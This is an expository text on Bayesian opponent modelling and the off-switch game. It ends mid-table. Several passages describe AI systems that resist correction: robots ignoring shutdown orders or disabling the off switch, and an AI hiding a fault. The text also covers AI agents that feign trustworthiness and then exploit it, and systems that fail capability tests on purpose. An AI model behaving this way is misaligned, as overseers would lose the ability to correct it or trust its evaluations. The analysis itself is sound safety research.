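Shadowing arises when two opponents produce the same return against the agent's current response. *A Deep Bayesian Policy Reuse Approach Against Non-Stationary Agents* (Zheng, Meng and colleagues) describes a cooperative version of the problem. Suppose a partner has ten possible policies, the agent has one matching response for each, and any mismatch gives a return of zero. The first mismatch rules out one policy and leaves the other nine equally likely. Using returns alone, the agent has to try its responses one at a time and needs 5.5 attempts on average to find the match, even if the partner's moves made its policy obvious from the start.

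The Deep BPR+ algorithm uses the opponent's moves as well as the returns. A neural network learns to imitate the opponent's recent behaviour, and the algorithm compares this imitation with a stored model of each known policy using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Each policy gets a weight inversely proportional to its divergence, and the algorithm multiplies its belief based on returns by these weights. If the returns leave two policies at 50% each, and their divergences are 0.1 and 0.4, the first gets four times the weight of the second and its probability rises to 80%.

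Zheng and colleagues justify the multiplication by treating the returns and the moves as independent evidence. But the return depends partly on the opponent's moves, so multiplying them counts some evidence twice and can make the agent too confident.

Deep BPR+ is also designed to make learning faster. BPR+ learns from scratch each time it meets a new opponent, which is feasible in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the last two moves describe the whole situation, but slow in a game that the agent sees as images. Zheng and colleagues train one network to reproduce all the existing responses. The responses share the first layers, which process the image, but each has its own final layers. For a new opponent, the agent keeps the shared layers and trains new final ones. Copying the most similar old response would also save time, but they warn that the agent might then explore too little and settle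 for a poor response. They compared Deep BPR+ with BPR and BPR+ in a cooperative grid game, a navigation game and simulated soccer, and report more accurate recognition, higher rewards and faster learning.

Observing moves helps to tell opponents apart only if they move differently. BPR+ sometimes misidentified Pavlov as tit-for-tat, since both cooperate with a cooperator. This error didn't reduce its payoff, because cooperating was the best reply to either opponent there. Misidentifying an exploiter as the reciprocator it imitates would lead to losses once the stakes rose.

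### Opponents that switch too quickly

Even when returns differ, the evidence may build up too slowly. Suppose the agent has been playing response 2 against opponent B, the probability of A has dropped to a minimum of 1%, and the opponent now switches to A. Each loss triples the odds of A and each win halves them. Since response 2 loses 60% of its games against A, A takes about a dozen games to become the more probable opponent. If the opponent switches every ten games, the agent will often use the wrong response.

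A higher minimum speeds this up. At 10%, the agent needs about six games. But two losses in a row are enough to make A as probable as B, and Response 2 loses twice in a row to B 4% of the time. DiGiovanni (2021) points out that in some games, an agent that never catches up falls short of the best possible play by a total that grows in proportion to the length of the game.

Updating after every move is another way to speed up recognition. Mridul, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Opponent Policy Detection in Multi-Agent MDPs*, do this with an algorithm called OPS-DeMo, which keeps a running error for each known policy. If a policy gave the observed action a probability of p, its error rises by 1 − p. The algorithm then subtracts an allowance for ordinary randomness:

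allowance = α · (expected error if the opponent follows the policy) + (1 − α) · (expected error if it acts at random)

The error cannot fall below zero. When the error for the policy the agent currently assumes reaches a threshold, the agent instead assumes the opponent is playing the policy with the lowest error.

The steady type from the sharing game returns favours with probability 0.9. Its expected error is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 per move, compared with 0.5 for random behaviour, so the allowance is 0.212 when α = 0.9. While the AI agent is steady, the running error tends to shrink by 0.032 per move. If the agent starts returning only half of the favours, the error grows by 0.288 per move and reaches a threshold of 2 after about seven moves. With α = 0.99, it would grow slightly faster, by 0.317, but while the agent was steady it would shrink by only 0.003 per move, so a run of bad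 luck could more easily cause a false alarm. Mridul and colleagues found that accuracy improved as they raised α from 0.8 to 0.99, but they warn that high values can produce false positives.

The running error can also miss a change of type. An AI agent that began to return every favour would produce an error of only 0.1 per move, less than the steady type itself produces, so the algorithm would never detect the change. HBA's product posterior would eventually detect it if both types were on HBA's list.

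Mridul and colleagues tested OPS-DeMo in a game where two predators must catch two prey on a grid. One predator changed its target every 100 steps, and the other had to work out which prey its partner was chasing. With OPS-DeMo, the second predator's average reward per episode was 89.97, with a standard deviation of 18.79. A predator that used PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, without recognition averaged 60.14, with a standard deviation of 53.02. This shows that recognising the partner's target helped, but it is weak evidence of how OPS-DeMo compares with other recognisers. The partner had only two policies, both already known, and Mridul and colleagues left out BPR+ on the grounds that it needs separate episodes.

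*BSI-PT* combines the two timescales. Its algorithm infers the opponent's strategy for choosing policies between episodes and tracks the policy itself during an episode. Lee, Huang and colleagues tested it in several games, including a simplified version of baseball, and report that it predicted more accurately and won more often than other variants of BPR.

### Opponents that recognise or exploit the agent

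The opponents discussed so far switch policies without regard to what the agent is doing. In *Towards Efficient Detection and Optimal Response against Sophisticated Opponents*, Yang, Hao and colleagues (2018) considered an opponent that also uses BPR. This opponent tries to recognise the agent's policy and respond to it, so it may have switched policies again by the time the agent has identified its last one.

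The Bayes-ToMoP algorithm keeps two beliefs. The first is BPR's usual belief about the opponent's policy. The second is an estimate of what the opponent believes about the agent's policy, which the algorithm uses to predict the opponent's next choice. It then combines this prediction with the first belief, weighting the prediction by a confidence value. If the first belief gives a policy 50%, the algorithm predicts that policy, and the confidence is 0.3, the combined probability is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 = 65%. The confidence rises while the agent's win rate is steady or improving and drops when the win rate declines. If the win rate falls to 70% or lower, the algorithm stops using the prediction, or resumes using it if it had already stopped.

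Yang and colleagues compared four algorithms in a soccer game on a 7 × 7 grid, against an opponent with six possible policies. One algorithm, DRON, is a neural network with a fixed number of sub-networks for different kinds of opponent. The table gives their average win rates.

| Algorithm | Opponent that uses BPR | Opponent that switches at random | Opponent that alternates between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
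| BPR | 49.8% | 99.4% | 66.3% |
| DRON | 74.8% | 76.5% | 75.4% |
| Deep BPR+ | 71.6% | 99.5% | 78.9% |
| Bayes-ToMoP | 99.8% | 98.2% | 98.5% |

BPR wins about half of its games against BPR because neither side can anticipate the other. Bayes-ToMoP wins almost all of its games against BPR, but does about one percentage point worse than BPR against the random switcher. It takes longer to recognise the switcher because it starts by assuming that its opponent is reasoning about it. Bayes-ToMoP's advantage comes from reasoning exactly one step further than its opponent, and disappears when it plays itself.

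Bayes-ToMoP treats the opponent's policy as new when the agent's recent win rate falls below a threshold. In another test, the opponent switched to an unknown policy after 200 episodes. Both Bayes-ToMoP and BPR+ detected the change and eventually learned the best response, but Deep BPR+ did better because it could build on its earlier responses. A low win rate can also mean that the opponent is predicting the agent's choices, in which case a response to the opponent's last policy would not help for long.

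An opponent that knows how the agent learns can exploit the agent as well as predict its next response. Suppose that in the Prisoner's Dilemma the agent cooperates until it has seen three defections in a row. The opponent can defect twice, cooperate for a while and repeat the pattern. Each pair of defections gives the opponent 2 points more, and the agent 6 points fewer, than if the opponent had cooperated. BPR+ might eventually classify this as a new policy and learn a response, but the opponent could then change the pattern.

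*Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) studies this kind of exploitation for no-regret learners, whose long-run average payoff is at least that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. The opponent of such a learner can secure at least its own Stackelberg value, the payoff it would get by committing to a strategy first and letting the learner respond. BPR isn't guaranteed to be no-regret, so the result doesn't apply to it directly, but it has the same weakness because its choices also follow predictably from past results.

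*Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (2024) instead looks for a strategy that the agent could commit to for the whole repeated game, when the opponent can respond with full rationality and take later rounds into account. A library of policies the agent has already met is not enough, because a rational opponent may respond with a policy it has never used before. To predict that policy, the agent needs to know what the opponent might want.

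## Uncertainty about goals: reward functions as types

Inverse reinforcement learning is an attempt to infer an opponent's goals from its behaviour. A reward function assigns a value to each state of the environment, and the method is to find one that would explain the opponent's choices.

Many reward functions usually fit an agent's observed behaviour. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir (2007) give the example of an agent that keeps taking an action which can lead to any of three states. A high reward in any one of those states would explain the agent's choice. The paper therefore treats the reward function as an unknown type and computes a posterior over the candidates.

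### From choices to a posterior

The method needs a prior over reward functions and a model of how choices follow from rewards. In Ramachandran and Amir's model, an agent with reward function R that is in state s takes action a with a probability proportional to

exp(α · Q*(s, a, R))

Q* is the total discounted reward the agent would get by taking action a and acting optimally afterwards. α measures how reliably the agent picks good actions. At α = 0 it chooses at random, and when α is large it almost always takes the best action. Multiplying the probabilities of the observed choices gives the likelihood of R, and Bayes' rule combines this with the prior.

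Suppose A thinks the AI agent is equally likely to be a reciprocator, who gains 2 more from returning a favour than from keeping the resource, or an exploiter, who gains 1 more from keeping it. With α = 1, the reciprocator returns favours 88% of the time and the exploiter 27%, so seeing one returned favour raises A's probability that the agent is a reciprocator to 0.77. With α = 0.1, both types choose almost at random, and the probability rises only to 0.54. How much A learns from a returned favour therefore depends on how competent A assumes the agent to be, and A cannot in general infer both competence and rewards from behaviour alone.

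Ramachandran and Amir also prove that an agent acting on such a posterior should maximise the average reward function. For example, if an action is equally likely to be worth 10 or −6, the agent should treat it as worth 2. The result assumes that the agent will learn nothing more about the rewards before it acts. If it can learn more, the uncertainty itself may affect what it should do.

### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

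*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies the idea to a robot meant to help a human. A robot that observes someone's morning routine can learn that the person wants coffee, but it should fetch that person coffee rather than try to get coffee for itself. In the paper's game, CIRL, the robot's payoff is therefore the human's reward, whatever that turns out to be.

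In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a chance move first draws the starting state and a parameter θ, which determines the reward function. The human sees θ and the robot doesn't, but both know the prior. In each round, both observe the state, choose actions and receive the same reward. CIRL is thus a Bayesian game in which only the human has a private type, and the human gains nothing by hiding it. Since θ is the only private information, the robot can play optimally by tracking only the current state and its posterior over θ.

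The human has a reason to teach the robot what she values. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, θ is the value of a paperclip to the human and 1 − θ is the value of a staple, with θ uniform between 0 and 1. The human makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 50 of each item or 90 of one. Suppose θ = 0.49. A human who ignores the robot makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot infers that θ is below 0.5, estimates it at 0.25 and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each instead, her own items are worth 1.00, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each is better for her whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 to 0.55).

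Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people act as if nobody were learning from them, so it would misinterpret such a teacher's actions. In a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly drawn reward functions, robots chose better routes after demonstrations designed to teach than after demonstrations that just collected the most reward. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a much faster way to solve CIRL games, which also works for humans who are not fully rational. In the paper's larger problems, too, the human teaches and the robot interprets her actions as teaching.

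These solutions are pairs of plans, one for the robot and one for the human, that fit each other. A designer can program the robot's plan, but has to hope that real users will follow the human's.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, use the same set-up to ask when a robot would let a human switch it off. The robot is considering an action. It can act at once, bypassing the human; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or defer, by announcing the action and letting the human either allow it or press the off switch. The human's type is the value of the action to her.

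Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. A human who knows the value allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so deferring yields 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The robot gains 4 by deferring because the human's decision is based on information the robot lacks.

If the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, she allows a good action with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e. Deferring then yields 6(1 − e) − 4e = 6 − 10e, which beats acting without deferring only when e is below 0.4. In general, if the robot thinks the action is good with probability p, and p is at least 0.5, it defers only when e is less than 1 − p, the probability that its own best guess is wrong. A robot that is 99% sure defers only to a human who errs less than 1% of the time.

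The next table changes one or two assumptions at a time to show which of them the result needs.

| Version of the example | Bypassing the human | Deferring |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 6 |
| The human decides by tossing a coin | 2 | 1 |
| The robot is certain the action is good, and the human errs 10% of the time | 10 | 9 |
| Asking the human costs 5 | 2 | 1 |
| The robot gets 10 from the action whatever it is worth to the human | 10 | 6 |
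| The human errs 10% of the time, and the robot can find out the value itself after disabling the switch | 6 | 5 |

The robot defers only in the original version. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge the problem in the last row, since in their model the human's decision is the only source of information about the action's value.

For a robot whose belief about the value is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they derive the advantage of deferring over the better of the other two options:

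Δ = σ² · E[π′] − |μ| · Pr(C)

Here π′ is the rate at which the human's probability of allowing the action rises with the action's value, and Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because her decisions track the action's value, and the second is what it would lose if she overruled it at random. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) drop the assumption of a normal distribution, which they consider unrealistic, and show that for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

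Deferring isn't always desirable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. A designer can make a robot safer by making it very unsure of everything, but this also makes it less useful. In their simulations, the robot was most useful when it was exactly as uncertain as the evidence justified, and extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from.

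### When the prior is wrong

The robot's willingness to defer depends on its own beliefs, which may be mistaken. Suppose the true probability that the action is good is 0.6, but the designer has given the robot a prior of 0.95, and the human errs 10% of the time. The robot expects 9 from acting and 8.5 from deferring, so it acts. Under the true probability, the expected payoff is 2 from acting and 5 from deferring. If the prior rules out the action being bad, the robot will interpret every attempt to switch it off as a human error.

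Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, makes this objection using the example of a robot that may have a programming error. The robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. One robot in ten has a sign error in its reward function and counts the −50 as +54. After the risky action, the human can order the robot to shut down before the reward or loss arrives. A faulty robot expects at least 2 from continuing, so it ignores the order. The human therefore loses 50 in 5% of cases, or 2.5 on average, which is more than the human can gain in all the other cases. Carey says an incorrect prior could cause the same problem.

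Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recommend that designers represent uncertainty accurately, and their theorems hold for a robot with the right prior. But people want an off switch mainly in case the designers make a mistake, and then the designers have already failed to follow the recommendation.

Another reply is to have the robot check its model. Carey discusses a proposal by Milli and colleagues in which the robot obeys all orders for a fixed number of steps and then tests how well its model predicts those orders. He objects that a robot protected against some kinds of model error will still resist correction when its model has other kinds.

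The designer could also hard-code obedience to the shutdown order. In Carey's example, the human then orders the safe action and afterwards a shutdown. Working robots yield 1. Faulty robots take the risky action anyway but then shut down, yielding 0, so the average is 0.9. This approach requires one small component to be correct instead of the entire prior, but it fails if a faulty robot can avoid situations where the human can give the order. Giving the robot a large reward for shutting down makes working robots shut down too. If the reward exactly equals what the robot would have received by continuing, the outcome depends on chance details, such as whether avoiding the button slightly lowers or raises the robot's reward.

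### When the AI knows something the human doesn't

In the original game, the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption but keeps the shared payoff and a rational human. In one of its examples, a human wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth the following.

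| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always defers, the human's best plan is to allow the code only on version 2.0, for an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and defers only when the code is modern, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. So even an assistant that shares the human's goal, and knows she is rational, may have a reason to bypass her.

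Garber and colleagues prove that if one player's information makes the other's redundant, the better-informed player can make every decision without loss. When each player knows something relevant that the other doesn't, giving the human more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the assistant always defers if the human sees only the first digit. If she sees the full number, the assistant runs one kind of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. Her extra information makes a better combination of decisions possible, but that combination requires the assistant to decide some cases alone.

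Communication can have the same effect. If the assistant can send enough messages to report everything it has observed, it can always defer. In the file example, one message for each kind of code is enough. The human then runs only compatible code, and the average payoff is (3 + 5)/4 = 2. When the assistant has too few messages for a full report, giving it one more never lowers the best achievable payoff, but Garber and colleagues show that it can make an assistant that always deferred almost never defer.

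Garber and colleagues argue that this may not be harmless, even though the assistant bypasses the human only when that serves her better on average. The payoff function may not capture everything she cares about, and she may then prefer an assistant that defers more than the function recommends. They leave open how often such cases occur in practice.

### Preferences as messages

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) recasts the off-switch game as a signalling game. The human first chooses between pairs of options, and these choices are her message to the robot. The robot uses them to compute a posterior over her utility function, then acts, does nothing or defers to her. As in the original analysis, the robot sometimes defers to a human who makes mistakes if it is uncertain of her utility function,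 but never if it is certain.

This matters for the choice of learning method, because a standard neural network that outputs a single best estimate of the utility function treats that estimate as certain. In 1,000 simulated games, each with 30 error-prone choices as the message, a robot that used such an estimate never deferred, while robots with even a rough approximation to the posterior sometimes did.

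Benavoli and colleagues also show that the way people are questioned can make them look irrational. Suppose someone rates plan X at 8 for speed and 2 for safety, and plan Y at 3 and 6. If she weights the two equally, X wins 5 to 4.5. If she puts 40% of the weight on speed, Y wins 4.8 to 4.4. Someone with no settled way of trading speed against safety may choose X one day and Y the next. A robot that assumes a single utility function will treat the reversal as an error, and if it is also certain of that function, it will stop deferring. Developers often train language models on this kind of forced choice between two answers. Benavoli and colleagues propose letting people say that they cannot compare the options, and having the robot learn several utility functions at once.

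Benavoli and colleagues propose a ranking in which obeying a shutdown order always comes before the task, so that no amount of completed work would lead a robot to ignore the order. But their model takes the human's wish to shut the robot down as given, so it doesn't cover a robot that can influence that wish, for example by hiding a fault from the human.

### Opponents that hide their goals

In all these games, the robot and the human have the same payoff, so Benavoli and colleagues can prove that the human does best to report her preferences honestly, at least when random errors don't affect her choices. An AI opponent with a different goal doesn't have this reason to be open about its goal, and a human who is unsure whether her own AI system shares her goals faces the same difficulty.

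Ramachandran and Amir assume that the observed agent maximises its reward and follows a policy that doesn't change over time or in response to earlier events. An exploiter violates the second assumption if it returns favours only until A trusts it. A could restore the assumption by including its own level of trust in the state, so that returning a small loan during a trial and returning a valuable resource afterwards count as different situations. But A would then have no observations of the second situation until it had risked the resource.

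Suppose A gives a probability of 0.5 to a reciprocator, 0.25 to an impatient exploiter that usually keeps what it gets, and 0.25 to a patient exploiter that behaves like a reciprocator during the trial. After ten returned loans, A can practically rule out the impatient exploiter. The other two types would both have returned the loans, so their odds are still two to one. The probability of an exploiter is now about one third, and further loans of the same size won't reduce it.

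If the agent returns a loan, A learns only that the agent values returning it, including any trust gained, at least as much as keeping it. To rule out a patient exploiter, A would have to lend something worth more to the exploiter than A's trust, as in the earlier separating equilibrium. If the AI agent could gain a great deal from being trusted, A might have to risk as much in the test as in the decision the test was meant to inform.

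## Uncertainty about rationality and capability

The choice rule in the previous section requires a number for how reliably the agent picks good actions, and a modeller rarely knows that number for a new AI system. Early chess programs avoided the problem by assuming an opponent that never makes mistakes. But real players have limits, and as Albrecht and Stone recount, researchers recognised that a program could get better results by taking those limits into account. A modeller who doesn't know the limits in advance treats them as part of the opponent's type.

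### Levels of reasoning and rates of error

Level-k models sort players by how many steps of reasoning about others they carry out. A level-0 player doesn't think about the others at all. A player at any higher level k assumes that everyone else is at level k − 1 and chooses the best response (BR) to what they would do:

a(k) = BR(a(k − 1))

The standard example is a game in which everyone guesses a number from 0 to 100, and the guess closest to two thirds of the average wins. Level-0 players guess at random and average 50, so level-1 players guess 33.3, level-2 players guess 22.2 and level-3 players guess 14.8. The guesses approach the equilibrium of 0 as the level rises. *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (Kim, 2025) reports that people's most common guesses correspond to levels 1 and 2.

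In a cognitive hierarchy model, a level-k player believes that the others are spread over all the lower levels. The Poisson version sets the share of players at level k to

f(k) = e^(−τ) · τᵏ / k!

where τ is the average level. Each player applies these shares to the levels below its own and rescales them to add up to 1. With τ = 1.5, a level-2 player thinks that 40% of the others are at level 0 and 60% at level 1. It expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40 and guesses 26.7. *CHBench* (2025) uses both kinds of model, with four levels, to score the strategic reasoning of language models.

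Quantal response models represent errors instead of limited depth. A player can choose any action, but chooses costly mistakes less often than cheap ones:

P(a) = exp(b · u(a)) / Σ exp(b · u(a′))

Here u(a) is the expected payoff of action a, and the sum runs over all available actions. This is the choice rule from the previous section, known as the Boltzmann rule, with b in place of α. In a quantal response equilibrium, every player's expected payoffs reflect the other players' errors.

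A modeller can infer a player's level only if different levels act differently. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) shows that this condition fails in a negotiation game that earlier researchers had used to test language models. In a simplified version, two players each claim some of a pool of items and get nothing if their claims overlap. A level-1 player claims the items that a level-0 player would leave, so a level-2 player claims the same items as the level-0 player. The modeller therefore can't tell level 2 from level 0 by looking at the claim.

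Zhang and Sarkar designed games that avoid this. In one, each player asks for between 50 and 70 points and receives that amount. Asking for exactly 2 less than the opponent earns a bonus of 24, and asking for exactly 1 less earns 8. Level 0 asks for 70, level 1 for 68, and so on down to 50 at level 10. If players also make random errors, a request for 66, the level 2 choice, could come from a player at another level, so the modeller needs to see several moves.

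### Why behaviour doesn't reveal both goals and rationality

The reciprocator in the previous section gained 2 from returning a favour and, with b = 1, returned 88% of favours. An agent that gains 4 and has b = 0.5 also returns 88%, because the predicted rate depends only on the gain multiplied by b. The return rate therefore can't distinguish the two agents, but this is mostly harmless because both want the same thing.

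Reversing both signs is more serious. Suppose an agent loses 2 by returning a favour and has b = −1, so it tends to choose whatever is worse for it. It returns 88% of favours, just as the reciprocator does. If both agents became better at getting what they want, the reciprocator would return favours more reliably, while the other agent would start keeping the resource.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a more general result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They split an agent into a reward function R and a planner p, which is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. A pair fits the observed policy π if p(R) = π. Every reward function fits every policy, because some planner ignores the reward and always produces that policy. More observation wouldn't help, because the result holds even if the observer knows what the agent would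 do in every situation. An assistant trying to serve such an agent can't rule out doing at least half as badly as the worst possible case.

A natural remedy is Occam's razor, which favours the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs its planner and reward function. Running the planner on the reward function produces π if the pair fits, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than π. But some absurd pairs are almost as simple as π. One describes an agent that wants nothing and follows π anyway. Another describes an agent that gets a reward of 1 for whatever π prescribes and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. A third reverses both signs, so the agent gets a reward of −1 for whatever π prescribes and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

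The same reversal works on a sensible explanation and adds very little to its length, so simplicity can't distinguish a reward function from its opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that sensible explanations are much more complex than the absurd ones, because a sensible explanation of human behaviour would have to specify each bias in detail, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The result about reversed signs doesn't depend on this conjecture.

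The shortest programme for π may itself contain a sensible planner and reward function, because running the planner on the reward function could be the shortest way to generate the behaviour. Favouring simplicity would then help the observer find these parts. But the observer would still need a rule for deciding which part is the planner and which is the reward function, and reversing the signs of both would still fit the behaviour.

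Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding assumptions about what counts as roughly rational behaviour or a plausible reward. People often agree about each other's preferences and mistakes, so they must already share such assumptions. In a Bayesian game, the list of types and the prior express these assumptions. If A considers only positive values of b, it has excluded the reversed agent before seeing any behaviour. That is reasonable for a human opponent, but with an AI system, A has less reason to trust intuitions that people developed by dealing with one another. However, the theorem covers only inference from behaviour, and a developer also knows how it trained the system and can examine its internal workings.

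### Reputation and a small chance of irrationality

A rational player can benefit from doubts about its rationality. Suppose two players know that they will play the Prisoner's Dilemma for a fixed number of rounds. If their rationality is common knowledge, both defect in the last round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first round. In 1982, David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson showed that a small chance of facing a player committed to tit-for-tat can lead rational players to cooperate by imitating that type. The number of rounds with a defection then stays below a limit that doesn't depend on the length of the game.

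The sharing game works in a similar way. Suppose A and the AI agent play it for 100 rounds, and A again gets 3 if the agent returns the favour, −2 if the agent keeps the resource and 0 if A withholds it. An exploiter gets 4 from keeping the resource, 2 from returning the favour and 0 if A withholds. A reciprocator is a fixed program that returns every favour, even in the last round. If A is certain that the agent is an exploiter, A never shares. Now suppose A thinks there is a 1% probability that the agent is a reciprocator.

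In the last round, A shares only if its probability that the agent is a reciprocator has reached 0.4. In the round before, 0.16 is enough. At that level, the exploiter returns favours just often enough for a return to raise A's probability to 0.4. A therefore gets a favour back with probability 0.16/0.4 = 0.4, which is its break-even point. With n rounds left, the threshold is 0.4ⁿ, and 0.4⁶ is already below 1%. A therefore shares in each of the first 94 rounds and the exploiter returns every favour, which gives A 282 points instead of 0. A's probability is still 1% after those 94 rounds, and the exploiter may keep the resource at any time in the last six.

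The committed type can also be hostile, such as a rival developer that never stops racing, and imitating it then makes the conflict worse.

An exploiter has to reason backwards from the end of the game to follow this strategy. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested whether Qwen 2.5 language models do so. Groups of four played a ten-round game in which each player received 20 tokens per round and could contribute to a common pot. Each contributed token returned 0.4 to every player, so the giver lost 0.6. People contribute less as this game goes on. The models' contributions stayed flat or rose at every model size, and didn't drop in a round that the prompt identified as the last. Yet the models did cooperate more when the end was uncertain. Teo concludes that they retrieve a level of cooperation that suits the kind of game, rather than working it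 out by reasoning backwards.

This was a working draft about one older family of models. Teo also cites a larger benchmark by Affonso in which language models switched to defection in the last round. A model may also cooperate to the end because it failed to detect that defecting had become safe.

### Capability as a hidden type

A success on a difficult task is strong evidence of ability. A failure is harder to interpret, because the agent may be incapable, may have made a mistake or may have failed on purpose. Let p be the prior probability that a system is capable and f the probability that a capable system fails deliberately. If a capable system otherwise succeeds and an incapable one always fails, Bayes' rule gives

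P(capable | failure) = p · f / (p · f + 1 − p)

With p = 0.5 and f = 0.5, the probability that the system is capable falls to 1/3 after a failure. If capable systems always fail on purpose, the probability stays at 0.5 because the test gives no information about capability.

Repeating the test helps only if a capable system decides afresh each time whether to fail deliberately. With f = 0.5 and independent decisions, five failures reduce the probability that the system is capable to 1/33, or about 3%. If a capable system instead decides once, with probability 0.5, to fail every test, that probability stays at 1/3 however many tests the system fails.

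A correct answer is weaker evidence of capability if the system could have guessed it. On a question with four possible answers, an incapable system that guesses is right a quarter of the time. With p and f both at 0.5, one correct answer raises the probability that the system is capable to only 2/3. A longer test can make a lucky pass very unlikely, but it doesn't solve the problem of a system that fails every question on purpose.

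The value of f depends on what the system expects to happen after the test. It has a reason to fail if it expects its developer to restrict it for showing a dangerous skill, and a reason to succeed if it expects the developer to replace it for performing badly. A tester could try to lower f by rewarding success. If there is an 80% chance that the reward outweighs a capable system's reason to hide its skill, f falls to 0.2, and the probability that a system that fails is capable is 1/6. But to estimate that chance, the tester must know something about the system's goals.

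### What people and language models expect of each other

In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025), 72 students played the guessing game in groups of three for a £3 prize, once against two other students and once against ChatGPT and Claude. The average guess was 29 against people and 23 against the models. The share of students who guessed 0 was 4.2% against people and 15.3% against the models. Of the 11 who guessed 0 against the models, six said the models would reason their way to 0, while four expected them to cooperate by sharing the prize.

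In fact, both models guessed 50. The students' mistaken belief didn't hurt their chances of winning, because any guess below 50 beats two opponents who both guess 50. The experiment used early models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2. Everyone played against people first, so practice may explain part of the difference between the average guesses. In the three sessions where students had played similar games before their guess against people, the difference was only 4.1 and not statistically significant.

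Language models also seem to expect more rationality from AI systems than from humans. Kim gave the guessing game to 28 models, 50 times under each of three descriptions of their opponents. For 21 of the models, the typical guess was 20 against humans and 0 against other AI models. The students' average guess was 29, and two thirds of that is about 19, so 20 would have been a good guess against people like them. Average guesses fell slightly further when the prompt described the opponents as AI models "like you". Kim interprets this as self-awareness and says the models rank themselves as the most rational players. But a model could produce the same guesses just by associating AI with the textbook solution to a famous game.

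Zhang and Sarkar used their less familiar games partly to rule out such memorisation. They tested four models against opponents at levels 0 to 9. When the prompt described the opponent's level, Gemma 4, Qwen 3.6 and DeepSeek v4 Pro chose the right action in 71% to 93% of trials, depending on the game. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in only 41% to 54%, but was within one level of the right answer at least 91% of the time. It worked out each best response correctly but tended to stop one step too soon.

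The models did much worse in most of the games when they had to infer the opponent's level from 30 of its past moves. Even when those moves contained little noise, accuracy ranged from over 80% in the game with requests from 50 to 70 to under 3% in a bargaining game. GPT-5.4 had similar difficulty in the hide-and-seek experiments.

Language models can still be better than people at recognising an opponent's pattern. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) compared 411 people with four language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, at rock-paper-scissors. Each game lasted 300 rounds against one of 15 simple bots. The frontier models won more often than the people. The researchers then searched automatically for short programmes that predicted each player's moves, and the best programmes for the stronger models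 contained more detailed models of the opponent. They caution that a programme that predicts behaviour well may not describe what causes it. The task was easier than inferring a reasoning level from 30 moves, because the bots followed exploitable rules for hundreds of rounds.

### Extreme policies in simulated development races

People's behaviour can be a poor guide to how language models will act. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 172 pairs of people play a simplified race between two AI developers. In each round, both players chose Safe, which moved them 1 step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps forward and gave a larger immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player in front won a prize of 100 but could lose everything.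 The probability of that loss rose with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

People chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 60% as when it was 90%, and their attitude to risk in a separate task didn't predict their choices. They were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent did, and tended to choose it more when they were behind. The researchers found these last two patterns in exploratory analyses they ran after their planned hypotheses had failed.

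In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) ran the same race with seven language models and compared the first five rounds with 340 human records.

| Player | Share of Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
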